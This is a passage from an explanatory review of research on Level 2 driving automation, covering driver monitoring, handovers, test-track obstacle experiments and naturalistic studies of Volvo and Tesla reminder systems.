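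- CD is the cumulative deficit, from −1 (plenty of spare capacity) to 1 (nobody can drive). Above zero, driver and car together cannot perform the whole driving task.
- VED is the vehicle engagement deficit, from 0 (the automation can do everything) to 1 (it can do nothing).
- DID is the driver involvement deficit, from 0 (the driver is fully able to drive) to 1 (the driver cannot contribute at all).

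The car cannot measure the driver's deficit directly, but it could estimate it as a weighted average of drowsiness, distraction, mental workload and similar factors. Alternatively, it could check whether the driver is taking in enough information for the current road, whatever else they are doing. By that standard, a driver who glances at a message on an empty road may still count as attentive.

In a hypothetical example, a driver has been on an empty motorway for 40 minutes and is a few kilometres from roadworks where the lane markings disappear.

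| Situation | DID | VED | CD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the journey | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| After 40 minutes | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| At the roadworks, driver still drowsy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| At the roadworks, driver alert again | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.1 |

1. **Estimate.** A camera registers long blinks and few mirror glances, and the driver's deficit rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The road is simple and the automation is working well, so the vehicle's deficit stays at 0.3.
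2. **Assess the risk.** The cumulative deficit is −0.1, so driver and car can just about manage between them. At the roadworks it would be 0.3, which is too high.
3. **Choose who does what.** The automation is already doing all it can. Handing the steering to a drowsy driver at once would be risky, so the car keeps steering and displays a question about the road.
4. **Check the effect.** If the driver's deficit falls to 0.2, they can take the wheel before the roadworks. If it does not fall, the car should come to a safe stop before it gets there.

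Halin and colleagues would adjust the automation first, and try to influence the driver only when that adjustment cannot make up for low involvement. They also want drivers to be free to rest if this does not significantly increase the risk. On an easy road with capable automation, their loop might let the driver withdraw, which is the passivity that George and colleagues warn against. A Level 2 driver has no right to rest, however low the estimated risk, so a car designed on this principle would encourage behaviour for which its driver could be blamed.

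Adding the two deficits also assumes that driver and car cooperate perfectly, as Halin and colleagues acknowledge, with each making up for the other's weaknesses. If both have a deficit of 0.3, the result is −0.4, which suggests ample spare capacity. But if the automation and a tired driver both miss dark motorcycles at dusk, that capacity does not help the motorcyclist. A silent failure would not appear in the calculation, because the car's rating of its own abilities would not change.

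Halin and colleagues list much of this as unfinished work. Nobody has yet established how to calculate a road's complexity in a way that predicts risk, or which combination of functions is safest for a given driver.

### False alarms and badly timed handovers

The loop depends on its estimate of the driver's state, which will often be wrong. Saito, Itoh and Inagaki note in *Bringing a Vehicle to a Controlled Stop* that existing drowsiness detectors tend to be unreliable. Even a fairly accurate detector would raise many false alarms, because drivers are alert most of the time. Suppose a system checks a driver once a minute for 1,000 minutes, and the driver is seriously drowsy for 20 of them. If it detects 90 per cent of the drowsy minutes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the alert ones, it will raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones.

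A false alarm that only triggers a question is annoying, but one that changes who is steering can take the driver by surprise. Cabrall and colleagues describe a simulator experiment by Natasha Merat and colleagues that compared returning control to drivers on a fixed schedule with returning it when they had looked away from the road for too long. Drivers controlled the car better after the scheduled handovers. Merat and colleagues attribute this to the predictable timing, but the other handovers came when drivers were not looking at the road, which could by itself explain the difference.

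A car that responds to inattention by switching off its lane centering will tend to return the steering when the driver is poorly able to steer. In *Drowsiness in conditional automation*, a driving experiment from Delft, most participants reported a high level of drowsiness in less than 15 minutes, and their steering was worse when they then took over. If such a car crashed after handing over, the driver's responsibility would also look simpler than it was, because any record of the crash would show the driver steering.

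Saito and colleagues test the driver before relying on them. Their scheme, for partly automated cars whose drivers must keep their hands on the wheel, shares control between driver and system to identify drowsiness, prevent the car from leaving its lane and bring it to a controlled stop. When a driver is already impaired, stopping the car makes more sense than trying to involve them. Measures that give drivers something to do are for earlier, when drivers are bored but still fit to drive.

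### Removing the supervising role

All of these measures still require someone to supervise the automation and are meant to make that job bearable; the alternative is to eliminate the job. Cabrall and colleagues reviewed research on supervising automation in driving and other fields and sorted its recommendations into six groups, though a study could fall into more than one.

| Approach | Example | Approximate share of studies |
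|---|---|---|
| Avoid the supervising role | Skip Level 2 | Under 5% |
| Reduce it objectively | Alternate manual and automated driving | 50% |
| Change how it feels | Haptic shared control | Under 20% |
| Train, select or reward people | Points for cooperative lane changes | 50% |
| Support the driver's thinking | Show clearly what the automation is doing | 70% or more |
| Use the surroundings and the task | Relate information to the current traffic | 70% or more |

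The figures show what researchers recommended, not what worked. People who study supervision are likely to suggest ways of improving it, so the small share of recommendations to avoid the supervisory role is weak evidence against avoiding it.

The case against having drivers supervise automation is that decades of experiments have found people to be poor at watching reliable machines, and none of the remedies has changed this for long. Victoria Banks and colleagues, who filmed people using Tesla's Autopilot, concluded that the human is fully protected only if the driver keeps control of the steering, the speed or both, or if the car drives without needing the driver at all. Cabrall and colleagues report that the second option would mean going straight to Level 4.

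Banks and colleagues' proposal would settle who is responsible more clearly than any prompt or button. But carmakers would have to withdraw a popular product before its replacement is ready, and even Level 3 has had few buyers. Drivers would also lose whatever help the automation gives them when they are tired or distracted.

The roles could instead be reversed, so that the person drives and the machine monitors them. In *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues investigated automation that steps in when the driver is distracted. Machines do not get bored, and a person who is steering has less reason to think of driving as the car's responsibility. In a 2016 simulator study that the earlier survey describes, backup automation led to better steering and higher acceptance than a system that handed control back and forth.

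However, drivers who know that the car will rescue them may allow themselves more distraction. The design theorist Donald Norman suggested in 2007 that a car could discourage this by feeling less stable than it was, so that the driver stayed careful while the computer kept precise control. Like the lever in Siebert and colleagues' experiment, which made drivers feel they were choosing when they were not, this relies on a false impression, though an opposite one. It would probably stop working once owners read about it. A backup system would also leave drivers to steer for the whole journey, even on the long, empty motorways where they most want relief from steering.

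## Staged automation on test tracks and public roads

Researchers working with Volvo Cars in Sweden put people in a real car whose automation seemed almost perfect, gave them half an hour of nearly trouble-free driving, and then confronted them with a hazard. This design avoided the drawbacks of both simulators and production cars. Simulator drivers know that a crash cannot hurt them, and few simulated drives last long enough for people to become passive. Production cars make mistakes at unpredictable moments, which keeps reminding drivers to watch.

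### A hidden driver in the back seat

In a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, participants believe they are using an automated system while a person, the "wizard", secretly operates it. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) describes a Volvo with a second steering wheel and pedals in the middle of the back seat, where the wizard sits. Participants sit in the driver's seat and cannot see these controls.

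The method suits studying passivity because a skilled wizard makes fewer mistakes than any system on sale. Drivers tend to pay less attention as automation gets better, so seeing the full effect requires automation that gives them almost no reason to step in. Participants also feel real braking and bends, and a real object lies in their path.

A drawback of staging automation is that other people have to be in the car. In the Swedish experiments, a test leader and a safety driver rode along, and participants may have assumed that these people would not let anything serious happen.

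### Thirty minutes, then an obstacle

In 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues published three experiments run at AstaZero, a test track near Gothenburg. All 106 participants worked for Volvo Cars, though not on automated driving. Each followed a robot-controlled car along a rural road at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic. The published accounts differ on whether test software or a hidden driver steered the participant's car, but in both it drove almost flawlessly.

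After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. Drivers could first see the obstacle about 11 seconds before reaching it, but the car in front then hid it until they were about 3 seconds, or 60 metres, away (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021, *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*).

The 30 people in the first experiment were told that the car could drive itself the whole way but that they should supervise it. They received no reminders to pay attention. Eleven looked away from the road for more than 8 seconds at a time, one for almost 40 seconds, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself, so the experiment does not show how many people would have crashed otherwise.

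In the other two experiments the car neither braked nor gave a warning. The 16 people in the second had read a manual that explained their responsibility, and they received a reminder whenever they looked away for too long. The 60 people in the third also had half an hour of training, in which they were told that the car would not detect objects on the road. Half of these 60 had to keep their hands on the wheel.

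Of these 76 drivers, 21 hit the obstacle, or 28 per cent.

| Drivers who crashed | Hands-on-wheel rule | No such rule |
|---|---|---|
| Inflatable car | 5 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Rubbish bag | 4 of 15 | 9 of 31 |
| Both | 9 of 30 (30%) | 12 of 46 (26%) |

Seeing the car make a mistake did not solve the problem either. In the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane after 15 minutes, and 6 of the 16 drivers let it. Fifteen minutes later, 5 of the 16 hit the rubbish bag. If a sense of danger keeps drivers involved, as Suryana proposes, the effect of one scare does not seem to last very long.

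### Seeing the hazard and waiting for the car

The reminders made long glances away from the road rare, as their designers intended. Pipkorn and colleagues reviewed the videos of the 76 drives and found that all but one driver had watched the road throughout the last two seconds. Yet about a third of those who crashed never put a hand on the wheel, and nearly half never began to steer.

After the event, drivers rated how much they had trusted the car to handle it. The times below are medians, in seconds before the car reached the obstacle.

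| | High trust (46 drivers) | Low trust (26 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Visible surprise | 7.6 | 7.3 |
| Hands on the wheel, if not already there | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Start of steering | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Crashes | 21 | 0 |

Both groups showed surprise at about the same time, so the high-trust drivers were not generally slower to notice that something was wrong. But they took 0.8 seconds longer to steer, during which a car at 70 km/h travels about 16 metres.

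Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to drivers expecting the car to deal with a hazard that its design leaves to them. Pipkorn and colleagues cite follow-up interviews in which 95 per cent of those who crashed said they had expected the automation to act. Most of those who avoided the obstacle had been unsure that it would, or had not expected it to.

Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay with predictive processing, a theory in which the brain predicts sensory input and responds when the prediction fails. For someone driving manually, an obstacle that grows quickly in the windscreen is a signal to brake. A driver who expects the car to brake can watch the same obstacle grow without alarm, because they expect it to grow a little before the car slows down. If the car doesn't brake, the driver may have no time left to steer.

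Other explanations are possible. Drivers rated their trust after the event, so those who had hit the rubbish bag without steering had an obvious reason to say that they trusted the car. Attention also mattered. About 70 per cent of those who crashed had looked at the road relatively little during the preceding half hour, so they may have needed longer to understand what they saw. Some participants also said that hitting a soft target in a controlled test was probably not dangerous. The 28 per cent figure therefore applies only to this event on this track and is not an estimate of how often drivers would crash on a road.

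Even so, the result suggests that a driver can watch the road without supervising the car. A camera would have rated most of these drivers as attentive in the last seconds before the crash.

It also suggests limits to briefings like the one George and colleagues gave their participants. At AstaZero, drivers received similar instructions, and the 60 who were also trained crashed about as often as the 16 who had only read the manual. The Delft participants, however, expected failures, so they had little reason to wait for the car to act.

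Victor and colleagues did not measure how responsible drivers felt. A driver could have felt responsible for the whole journey while believing that the car was supposed to brake for obstacles. Such a driver would need a more accurate idea of what the car could do, and feeling more responsible might not help.

### Hands on the wheel

All drivers in the third experiment had the same training. Of the 30 who had to keep their hands on the wheel, 9 crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 without that rule. Drivers with the rule started steering 1.3 seconds before the obstacle and the others 1.6 seconds before it, but this difference was not significant.

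With groups this small, the rule could still have a worthwhile effect. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a crash rate 16 percentage points lower to one 29 points higher. The experiment does show that resting hands on the wheel doesn't guarantee that a driver will avoid a crash, since seven of the nine people who crashed under the rule already had their hands there.

Hands on the wheel may help more when the car steers wrongly. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment by Robert Llaneras and colleagues in which the car drifted out of its lane without warning. Drivers coped better if the system had made them take hold of the wheel after they ignored reminders to look at the road. This makes sense because a driver can feel an unwanted turn through the wheel but can't feel an obstacle straight ahead.

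Pipkorn suggests that the car could go further with drivers who seem disengaged by requiring them first to rest their hands on the wheel, then to resist a torque from the system, and finally to steer. The second step would deliberately create a small steering conflict to counter passivity. The idea is untested, and although it might work, it could also make drivers feel forced.

Another option is to make drivers trust the car less. Pipkorn and colleagues recommend designs that keep trust low enough that drivers respond but not so low that they switch the system off. They note that if the system held its lane less precisely, drivers would probably trust it less and steer more often. Carmakers would then have to sell a system that drives worse than it could.

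### The same obstacle after a takeover request

Pipkorn and colleagues later repeated the obstacle event, this time with automation that took full responsibility for driving and let participants look away and do other things. After 30 minutes, the car prompted them to take over either 18 or 9 seconds before it would have reached the obstacle, and nobody crashed.

These drivers were free to pay less attention beforehand than the supervising drivers, so the request must have compensated for much of that difference. It directed them back to driving and made clear who would handle what came next. Participants had to hold down two buttons for about 0.6 seconds to switch the automation off, after which they knew they were driving.

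Requesting a takeover 9 seconds ahead does not work for silent failures in a Level 2 car, because the car would have to detect the problem that early. The supervising drivers crashed into objects that their car had not detected.

A third group, perhaps more relevant to Level 2, drove with adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance but leaves steering to the driver. These drivers met the same obstacle without a takeover request, and none crashed either. This fits the view that drivers who continuously perform part of the driving task remain ready to act. But the supervising drivers took part in separate experiments with different instructions, so steering may not be the only reason for the difference.

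Requests worked less smoothly on public roads. Thirty people drove the Wizard-of-Oz car for an hour near Gothenburg and received four requests each, with no staged hazard. All switched the automation off within 10 seconds, but their attention to the road took about 15 seconds to return to the level of manual driving. Most looked first at the instrument display, and about 5 per cent took control without looking ahead. They became responsible for traffic they had not yet seen when they pressed the buttons, much like the simulator drivers who approved a lane change without checking the mirror.

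### What a real car adds

According to Pipkorn, simulators can usually show which of two designs leads to faster or safer driving, but they often get the size of the difference wrong. Without real motion, drivers may brake or swerve harder than they would on a road, and may take more risks. A test track therefore gives a better estimate of how many seconds drivers need or how sharply they steer.

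Pipkorn found much milder after-effects of automation than earlier simulator studies had. Some of those studies reported late reactions and violent swerves after drivers took over. But drivers in those studies typically got the request to take over when the hazard appeared, with 7 seconds or less to a crash at 120 km/h. The test-track drivers had time to stop what they were doing and take the wheel before the obstacle came into view. This extra time alone might explain their better driving, and Pipkorn proposes running the same set-up in a simulator and on a track to find out.

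### Who feels responsible on a real road

While the track experiments measured crashes, Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Who's in charge?*, asked drivers about control and responsibility after a real journey. Twenty people drove a Volvo for about 90 minutes through rush-hour traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area and could use a Level 2 system whenever they liked. In dense traffic the car also offered a Level 4 mode, in which a hidden driver took over, the participant's steering wheel locked, and the centre screen offered apps such as YouTube.

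Before setting off, participants received written and spoken explanations of both modes and of their responsibility in each. Even so, only two participants' sense of responsibility matched what they had been assigned in both modes.

That figure makes Level 2 look worse than it was. *Who's in charge?* (Erhardsson and Lidander, 2020), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology with Volvo Cars, breaks down the answers of 19 drivers in what appears to be the same study. Not every driver commented on both modes.

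| Who participants felt was responsible | Level 2 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The driver | 13 | 10 |
| The driver to some extent | 2 | 3 |
| The system | 2 | 5 |

About three-quarters of those who commented on Level 2 correctly felt responsible. Most of the mismatch between felt and actual responsibility came from people who still felt responsible at Level 4, where the system was in charge. They may enjoy a film less as a result, but their mistake is less dangerous than not feeling responsible when the driver is in charge.

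Five people felt that the system was responsible at Level 4, and only two of them clearly felt responsible at Level 2. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that someone who learns to give up responsibility in one mode may also do so in the other.

At Level 2, drivers most often said they felt responsible because they were still steering and monitoring. At Level 4, the most common reason was that they were sitting in the driver's seat. Novakazi and colleagues conclude that drivers generally felt less responsible the more control the system exerted, but the Level 4 answers show that felt responsibility does not depend on control alone. Their evidence comes from interviews, and the study did not vary the amount of control while keeping everything else the same.

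Some drivers said the steering support made them feel that they were competing with the car for control. They took this as a sign that the car wanted to drive and that they could therefore disengage. Forceful steering could then cause the disengagement that designers hope it will prevent. These drivers seem to have read the force as the car's offer to take over, unlike the Delft participant, who felt forced into certain moves.

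### Symbols, checklists and experienced owners

Erhardsson and Lidander tried to correct mismatches with symbols on the instrument display. One design labelled whoever was responsible, and another used a ring to show how control was divided between driver and car. Many of the 101 people who judged the designs in an online survey found them unclear. Only 9 per cent understood from the Level 4 ring that they could lie back and relax.

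The researchers then interviewed ten regular users of Level 2 systems, most of them Volvo drivers. They felt almost fully responsible when using the system, and more responsible for supervising it than for controlling the car. They did not think the ring would do much to change how responsible they felt, and Erhardsson and Lidander concluded that a symbol alone was not enough.

Several of these owners treated the instruction to keep their hands on the wheel as optional, precisely because they felt responsible for the driving. Attention reminders may therefore influence confident drivers least when they take full responsibility and trust their own judgement.

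Erhardsson and Lidander also turned their findings into a checklist for designers. Its questions include whether the steering wheel and the display give conflicting messages about the driver's role, and whether the design accounts for drivers coming to trust the car too much after a long period without problems. The questions are sensible, but the thesis includes no test of whether a car designed with the checklist changes how drivers feel or behave.

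They noticed that drivers spoke of the car as a second party that shared the work. Their most specific proposal is that a Level 2 system might instead adjust the steering only while the driver is steering. Drivers might then experience its help as an improvement in their own driving. As with backup automation, though, they would have to steer for the whole journey.

The interviews also suggest that owners learn where their system fails, which reminds them that they are responsible. But they also learn where it always works, such as on part of their commute, and may relax there. A single staged drive of 30 or 90 minutes cannot capture this learning, so recordings of owners over weeks are better suited.

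### Losing track of who is doing what

A driver can accept the responsibility assigned for each mode and still be wrong about which mode the car is in. *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles* (Kim, 2024) reports a study on public roads in which drivers of a car with several levels of automation became confused about the mode when the car switched modes.

Kim followed this up with an online survey about what happens after a driver intervenes. If a driver brakes while the car is controlling both speed and steering, the car might hand back control of both, or it might hand back only speed and keep steering. Respondents had no dominant view of how such transitions work. Production cars are little guide, since some keep centering in the lane when the driver steers and others stop doing so. A driver who guesses wrongly may believe the car is steering when they are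 responsible for it themselves.

Novakazi and colleagues argue that drivers need to know what each mode can do as well as which one is active. The AstaZero drivers who crashed are an example, because they had only one mode to keep track of and still expected it to avoid the obstacle.

More information from the car could help, depending on what it conveys. In simulator experiments, Kim found that telling drivers about the automation's manoeuvres, particularly through sound, increased their trust and acceptance. At AstaZero only drivers with high trust crashed, so a Level 2 car that announces its manoeuvres would also have to make its limits clear.

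## Recordings of drivers in production cars

In a naturalistic driving study, researchers fit cameras and recorders to production cars and film people on ordinary journeys, usually for weeks. Nobody stages a hazard, and no experimenter sits in the car. The recordings can show whether drivers keep supervising the automation once they are used to it.

### How researchers film and code ordinary driving

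Several of these studies come from the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which lends volunteers a car for a month. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, used four camera views from Teslas: the driver's face, the driver's seat, the central display and the road ahead. Trained coders reviewed the relevant clips frame by frame and marked where the driver was looking, how many hands were on the wheel and what else the driver was doing. A second coder checked 30 per cent of the clips.

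The coding rules affect the results. A hand resting on the wheel counted as a hand on the wheel, even if it gave the driver little control. Looking at the central display counted as related to driving, because that screen shows both the car's speed and entertainment, and coders could not tell which the driver was looking at. For about a third of the alerts, coders could not code the driver's gaze, often because of darkness or sunglasses.

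A harder problem is that drivers choose when to switch the automation on. Carey's *Trust but Verify* describes research by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American road safety charity, in which drivers used driver assistance more when the motorway demanded less of them. A driver who eats a sandwich with the automation on might have eaten it on the same quiet stretch with it off. Researchers can partly avoid this by comparing the same drivers in early and late weeks. In *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues instead added experimental control conditions to six to eight weeks of everyday driving.

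### A month with Volvo's Pilot Assist

IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports that drivers were more than three times as likely to disengage after a month with Volvo's Pilot Assist as at the start. IIHS and MIT originally reported in November 2020 that they were more than twice as likely, but the researchers later found errors in the video coding and recalculated.

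The original sample was 20 volunteers in Massachusetts, half of whom drove a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control but no lane centering. The researchers dropped the Evoque data, which had not gone through the same checks, and kept the 10 people who drove a Volvo S90. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) defined disengagement as using electronics in a way that occupied the eyes and hands, or taking both hands off the wheel.

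When the Volvo drivers used adaptive cruise control alone, and so still had to steer, they were no more disengaged than in manual driving. This fits the Swedish track experiments, in which everyone who steered with adaptive cruise control avoided the obstacle. But only 4 of the 10 drivers used cruise control alone once they knew both systems, and those 4 did so rarely.

A re-analysis of the same 10 drivers shows how little driving these results rest on. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, had 1.6 hours of usable motorway footage with Pilot Assist from the first fortnight and 1.0 hours from the second. Drivers had both hands off the wheel for 0.5 per cent of the earlier footage and 6.2 per cent of the later footage, which is about four minutes. The odds of hands-off driving were 9.6 times higher than in the first fortnight and 17.4 times higher than in manual driving.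 (IIHS's correction gives 17 times as the increase since the start of the study.)

The odds of using devices, eating, grooming or similar activities were 3.3 times higher than in the first fortnight, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.96 to 11.2, which includes no change. The evidence that drivers let go of the wheel is therefore stronger than the evidence that they did more of these other activities.

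### Three versions of the same system

Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the project, so Reagan and colleagues could compare three groups. Ten people drove before either update, ten between the two and nine after both. The first update kept the steering support working on stretches where it had cut out before, such as curves and exits without lane markings. The second made the hands-on-wheel reminders clearer and more insistent. The table shows the share of time drivers spent on activities that occupied their eyes and hands.

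| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| Between the updates | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| After both updates | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

The first two groups started cautiously and became more distracted while using Pilot Assist as the month went on. The third group was distracted about a third of the time from the start, so some drivers apparently relax their supervision very quickly.

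The middle group almost never took both hands off the wheel, but the share of their time with Pilot Assist on that they spent eating, grooming and handling objects rose from 1.1 to 24 per cent. They used the system for only 0.6 hours in the second fortnight, so a few long meals could account for much of the increase. Still, a driver can clearly follow a hands-on-wheel rule while eating with one hand.

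Ian Reagan, who led the study, told IIHS that the researchers could not say for sure whether the software caused the differences between the groups. Better steering support may have made drivers more complacent, as UNECE warns, but the third group also drove more on motorways, and their training emphasised the system's benefits, while the other groups heard more about its limits.

Volvo said that the updates also let drivers steer more before lane centering went inactive, which is a step towards cooperative steering. The third group was highly distracted, which suggests that cooperative steering may not keep drivers involved, but the groups were recruited and trained differently, so this is weak evidence either way. IIHS has also surveyed owners of cars with cooperative steering, though surveys rely on what drivers say about themselves.

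The stronger reminders may have affected how long drivers let go of the wheel. In the third group, hands-off spells with Pilot Assist lasted about 4 seconds throughout the month, whereas in the first group the average rose from 5 to 11 seconds. Volvo representatives think the updates contributed to this difference. If so, the reminders kept hands-off spells short but did not make drivers less distracted.

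Reagan and colleagues describe an on-road experiment in which Amy McDonnell and colleagues had people drive the same routes before and after six weeks with a partly automated car. By the second test, drivers' workload with the automation on had fallen, but only on the less complex motorway. This is consistent with George and colleagues' concern about uneventful roads, although a lower workload does not necessarily mean that drivers had stopped supervising.

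### Tesla's reminders over four weeks

Mueller and colleagues studied the reminders. Their 14 participants, 12 of them men, had never used partial automation. After an hour and a half of training, each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation, and triggered 3,858 reminders on 1,233 trips, about one every three miles.

Autopilot inferred from the turning force on the steering wheel whether the driver's hands were on it. If it did not detect them, the central display showed an icon, a written instruction and a flashing blue light. If the driver did not respond, the icon turned red and the car added tones. In the last stage, the tone became continuous, the car slowed, and the driver lost access to automatic steering for the rest of the trip, which the researchers call a lockout. The system could skip stages.

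Drivers ended 98 per cent of the sequences during the first, silent stage. Another 72 escalated, and 16 of those led to a lockout.

| Week | First alerts only, per 1,000 Autopilot miles | Escalated alerts, per 1,000 Autopilot miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

By the fourth week, the rate of first alerts had risen by 26 per cent and the rate of escalations had fallen by 64 per cent. First alerts became almost half a second shorter after the first week, which Mueller and colleagues interpret as drivers learning to respond faster. But drivers whose hands were off the wheel took just as long to put one back in week 4 as in week 1, about 2.8 seconds. Among drivers who took both hands off again soon after an alert, the delay before they did so fell by about 1.1 seconds over the month.

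Drivers' behaviour around the first alerts also changed between week 1 and week 4. The share of time they had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. The share they spent looking down or over their shoulder rose by 9 points, as did the share they spent on activities unrelated to driving. The researchers coded only the alerts and up to 10 seconds before and after them, so these figures do not measure how distracted drivers were over whole journeys.

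The alerts drew many drivers' eyes from the road to the display. Drivers looked at the road and mirrors 77 per cent of the time just before a first alert, 56 per cent during it and 74 per cent afterwards. This matters little when an alert lasts three seconds, but a written message on a central screen is an odd way to restore attention to the road.

Many alerts were also unnecessary under the system's own rule. In about half of the first alerts that coders could classify, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. The same was true of eight of the nine lockouts in which coders could see the driver's hands. A lockout therefore does not prove that the driver had let go of the wheel, although drivers who were holding it may still have been inattentive.

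### A timetable or a deterrent

In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, argues that people learn whatever the system trains them to do. If the car accepts an occasional brief response as attention, drivers will learn to give that response. On this view, drivers learn when to expect reminders and fit other activities in between.

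The Tesla recordings are consistent with this, but the study had no comparison group without reminders. The participants were also getting used to an unfamiliar car, and growing comfort alone could explain why they took their hands off the wheel more. But comfort alone should also have led to more escalations, and those became rarer. This suggests that drivers learned how the alerts worked.

Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, emphasises that escalating reminders are very effective at changing behaviour. The recordings support this, since long lapses became less common. The evidence for lockouts is much weaker. Only four drivers experienced one, and a single driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The fall from nine lockouts to one therefore largely reflects one person's behaviour, and nobody can separate the effect of losing the system from that of the alarms that came first.

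Three of the four drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on after a lockout. Mueller and colleagues infer that slowing the car may not be enough for some people without a lockout. They also suggest that some drivers may not have seen or understood the message that the system was unavailable. A trial that randomly gave some drivers a version without lockouts would show how much the lockouts add.

The two interpretations are compatible. Drivers seem to have tolerated mildly annoying alerts but avoided losing the system, which they disliked. Mueller and colleagues suggest that cars could escalate sooner for drivers who have triggered alerts often during a trip. Drivers could then no longer treat each alert as if it were the first. But with a sensor that raises half its alerts when a hand is already on the wheel, escalating sooner would also penalise many drivers who were following the rule.

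Whether frequent short lapses are safer than occasional long ones depends on how quickly trouble develops. Suppose that in ten minutes one driver looks away once for 30 seconds, and another looks away ten times for 6 seconds each. The automation fails silently at a random moment in those ten minutes, and the driver has either 2 or 4 seconds to look up.

| | One 30-second lapse | Ten 6-second lapses |
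|---|---|---|
| Share of time looking away | 5% | 10% |
| Chance of looking up too late, 2-second limit | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Chance of looking up too late, 4-second limit | 4.3% | 3.3% |

In this example, short lapses are worse than long ones for sudden failures but better for slower ones, so reminders that replace long lapses with more numerous short ones may help in some emergencies and do harm in others. The calculation assumes that drivers understand the situation as soon as they look up, which the crashes at AstaZero make doubtful.

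### Compliance and felt responsibility

A driver who responds to an alert has noticed it and knows what the car requires. They may respond because they accept that supervising is their job or because they want to keep using the system, and the two motives look the same on video. Neither the Volvo nor the Tesla study measured how responsible drivers felt.

Ignoring a reminder is just as ambiguous. The driver may feel fully responsible and see no need for the reminder, as some owners in the Chalmers thesis did, or may already have a hand on the wheel and think the alert is a mistake.

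Pnina Gershon, the MIT researcher who worked on both studies, uses the term "check behaviours" for brief actions that meet a monitor's threshold without fully restoring attention. Drivers develop them with cameras as well as wheel sensors, according to MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics' *NTSB Investigation into Fatal BlueCruise Crashes Highlights Opportunity for Human-Aware Technology* (2026). A carmaker that counted such actions as engagement would record drivers as compliant when they were barely supervising.

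Drivers' unprompted actions are probably better evidence. Someone who looks up before a junction, or takes the wheel when a lorry starts to drift, is treating the traffic as their concern. *April Updates on AgeLab Driving Research* (Wu, 2026) describes MIT recordings in which drivers' behaviour, the car's motion and the surroundings changed several seconds before a transfer of control. Drivers may also act early out of habit or fear, so researchers would still need to ask them, soon after a filmed event, whose job they had thought it was to respond.

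*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, November 2026) presents a much larger collection of takeovers, with 16,446 clips from 364 drivers and 99 vehicle models. Wang and Zhou reviewed 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another vehicle, leaving out turns, deliberate lane changes and stops at lights. In 65.6 per cent of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the system disengaged.

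Many drivers evidently step in without waiting for the automation to disengage. But the driver's own braking or steering can switch the system off, so the order of events does not show that the driver had noticed something the system had failed to detect. The clips show only the road, so viewers cannot tell how attentive the driver was beforehand. The recordings came from cars running openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners install themselves, and those owners may be unusually interested in how their cars drive.

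Taking over did not end the danger immediately. In 2,031 cases the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5 per cent of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the time to collision reached its lowest point on average about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. A crash at that moment would occur under manual control, although the car had begun closing on the vehicle ahead while the automation was driving.

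### Camera-monitored and hands-free systems

The Tesla cars in Mueller and colleagues' study monitored drivers only through the steering wheel. Autopilot now also uses a driver-facing camera, according to IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*. A camera can detect a driver who holds the wheel while looking at a phone, so the exact pattern of alerts may be different today. The Volvo recordings are even older, from 2016 to 2019.

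Hands-free systems depend more on such cameras because they seldom prompt drivers to hold the wheel. In tests by the American motoring organisation AAA (2025), the systems did so about every 15 minutes.

Newer recordings still point to more distraction when the automation is on. *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?* (Klauer, Dunn and colleagues, 2026) used four naturalistic datasets and found that drivers did other tasks more often, and for more of the time, when partial automation was active than when it was available but switched off. As in the Volvo study, part of this difference may arise because drivers choose to use the system on easy roads.

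Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission seeking exemptions from European rules, gives a more favourable picture of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the company's Level 2 system for city streets and motorways. It reports that the car had warned the driver about inattention in the seven seconds before only 2.5 per cent of 513 million lane changes in North America. Tesla takes this as a sign that drivers were highly attentive.

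The figure counts only the lapses that Tesla's monitoring detected, so it could miss both daydreaming and check behaviours. Tesla also reports that in European tests, over 90 per cent of drivers looked at a mirror, side window or the car's screen before the car crossed the lane line. That compares well with the simulator study in which 11 of 36 drivers approved a lane change without looking in the mirror. But the European tests used engineering vehicles and counted drivers who glanced only at the screen.

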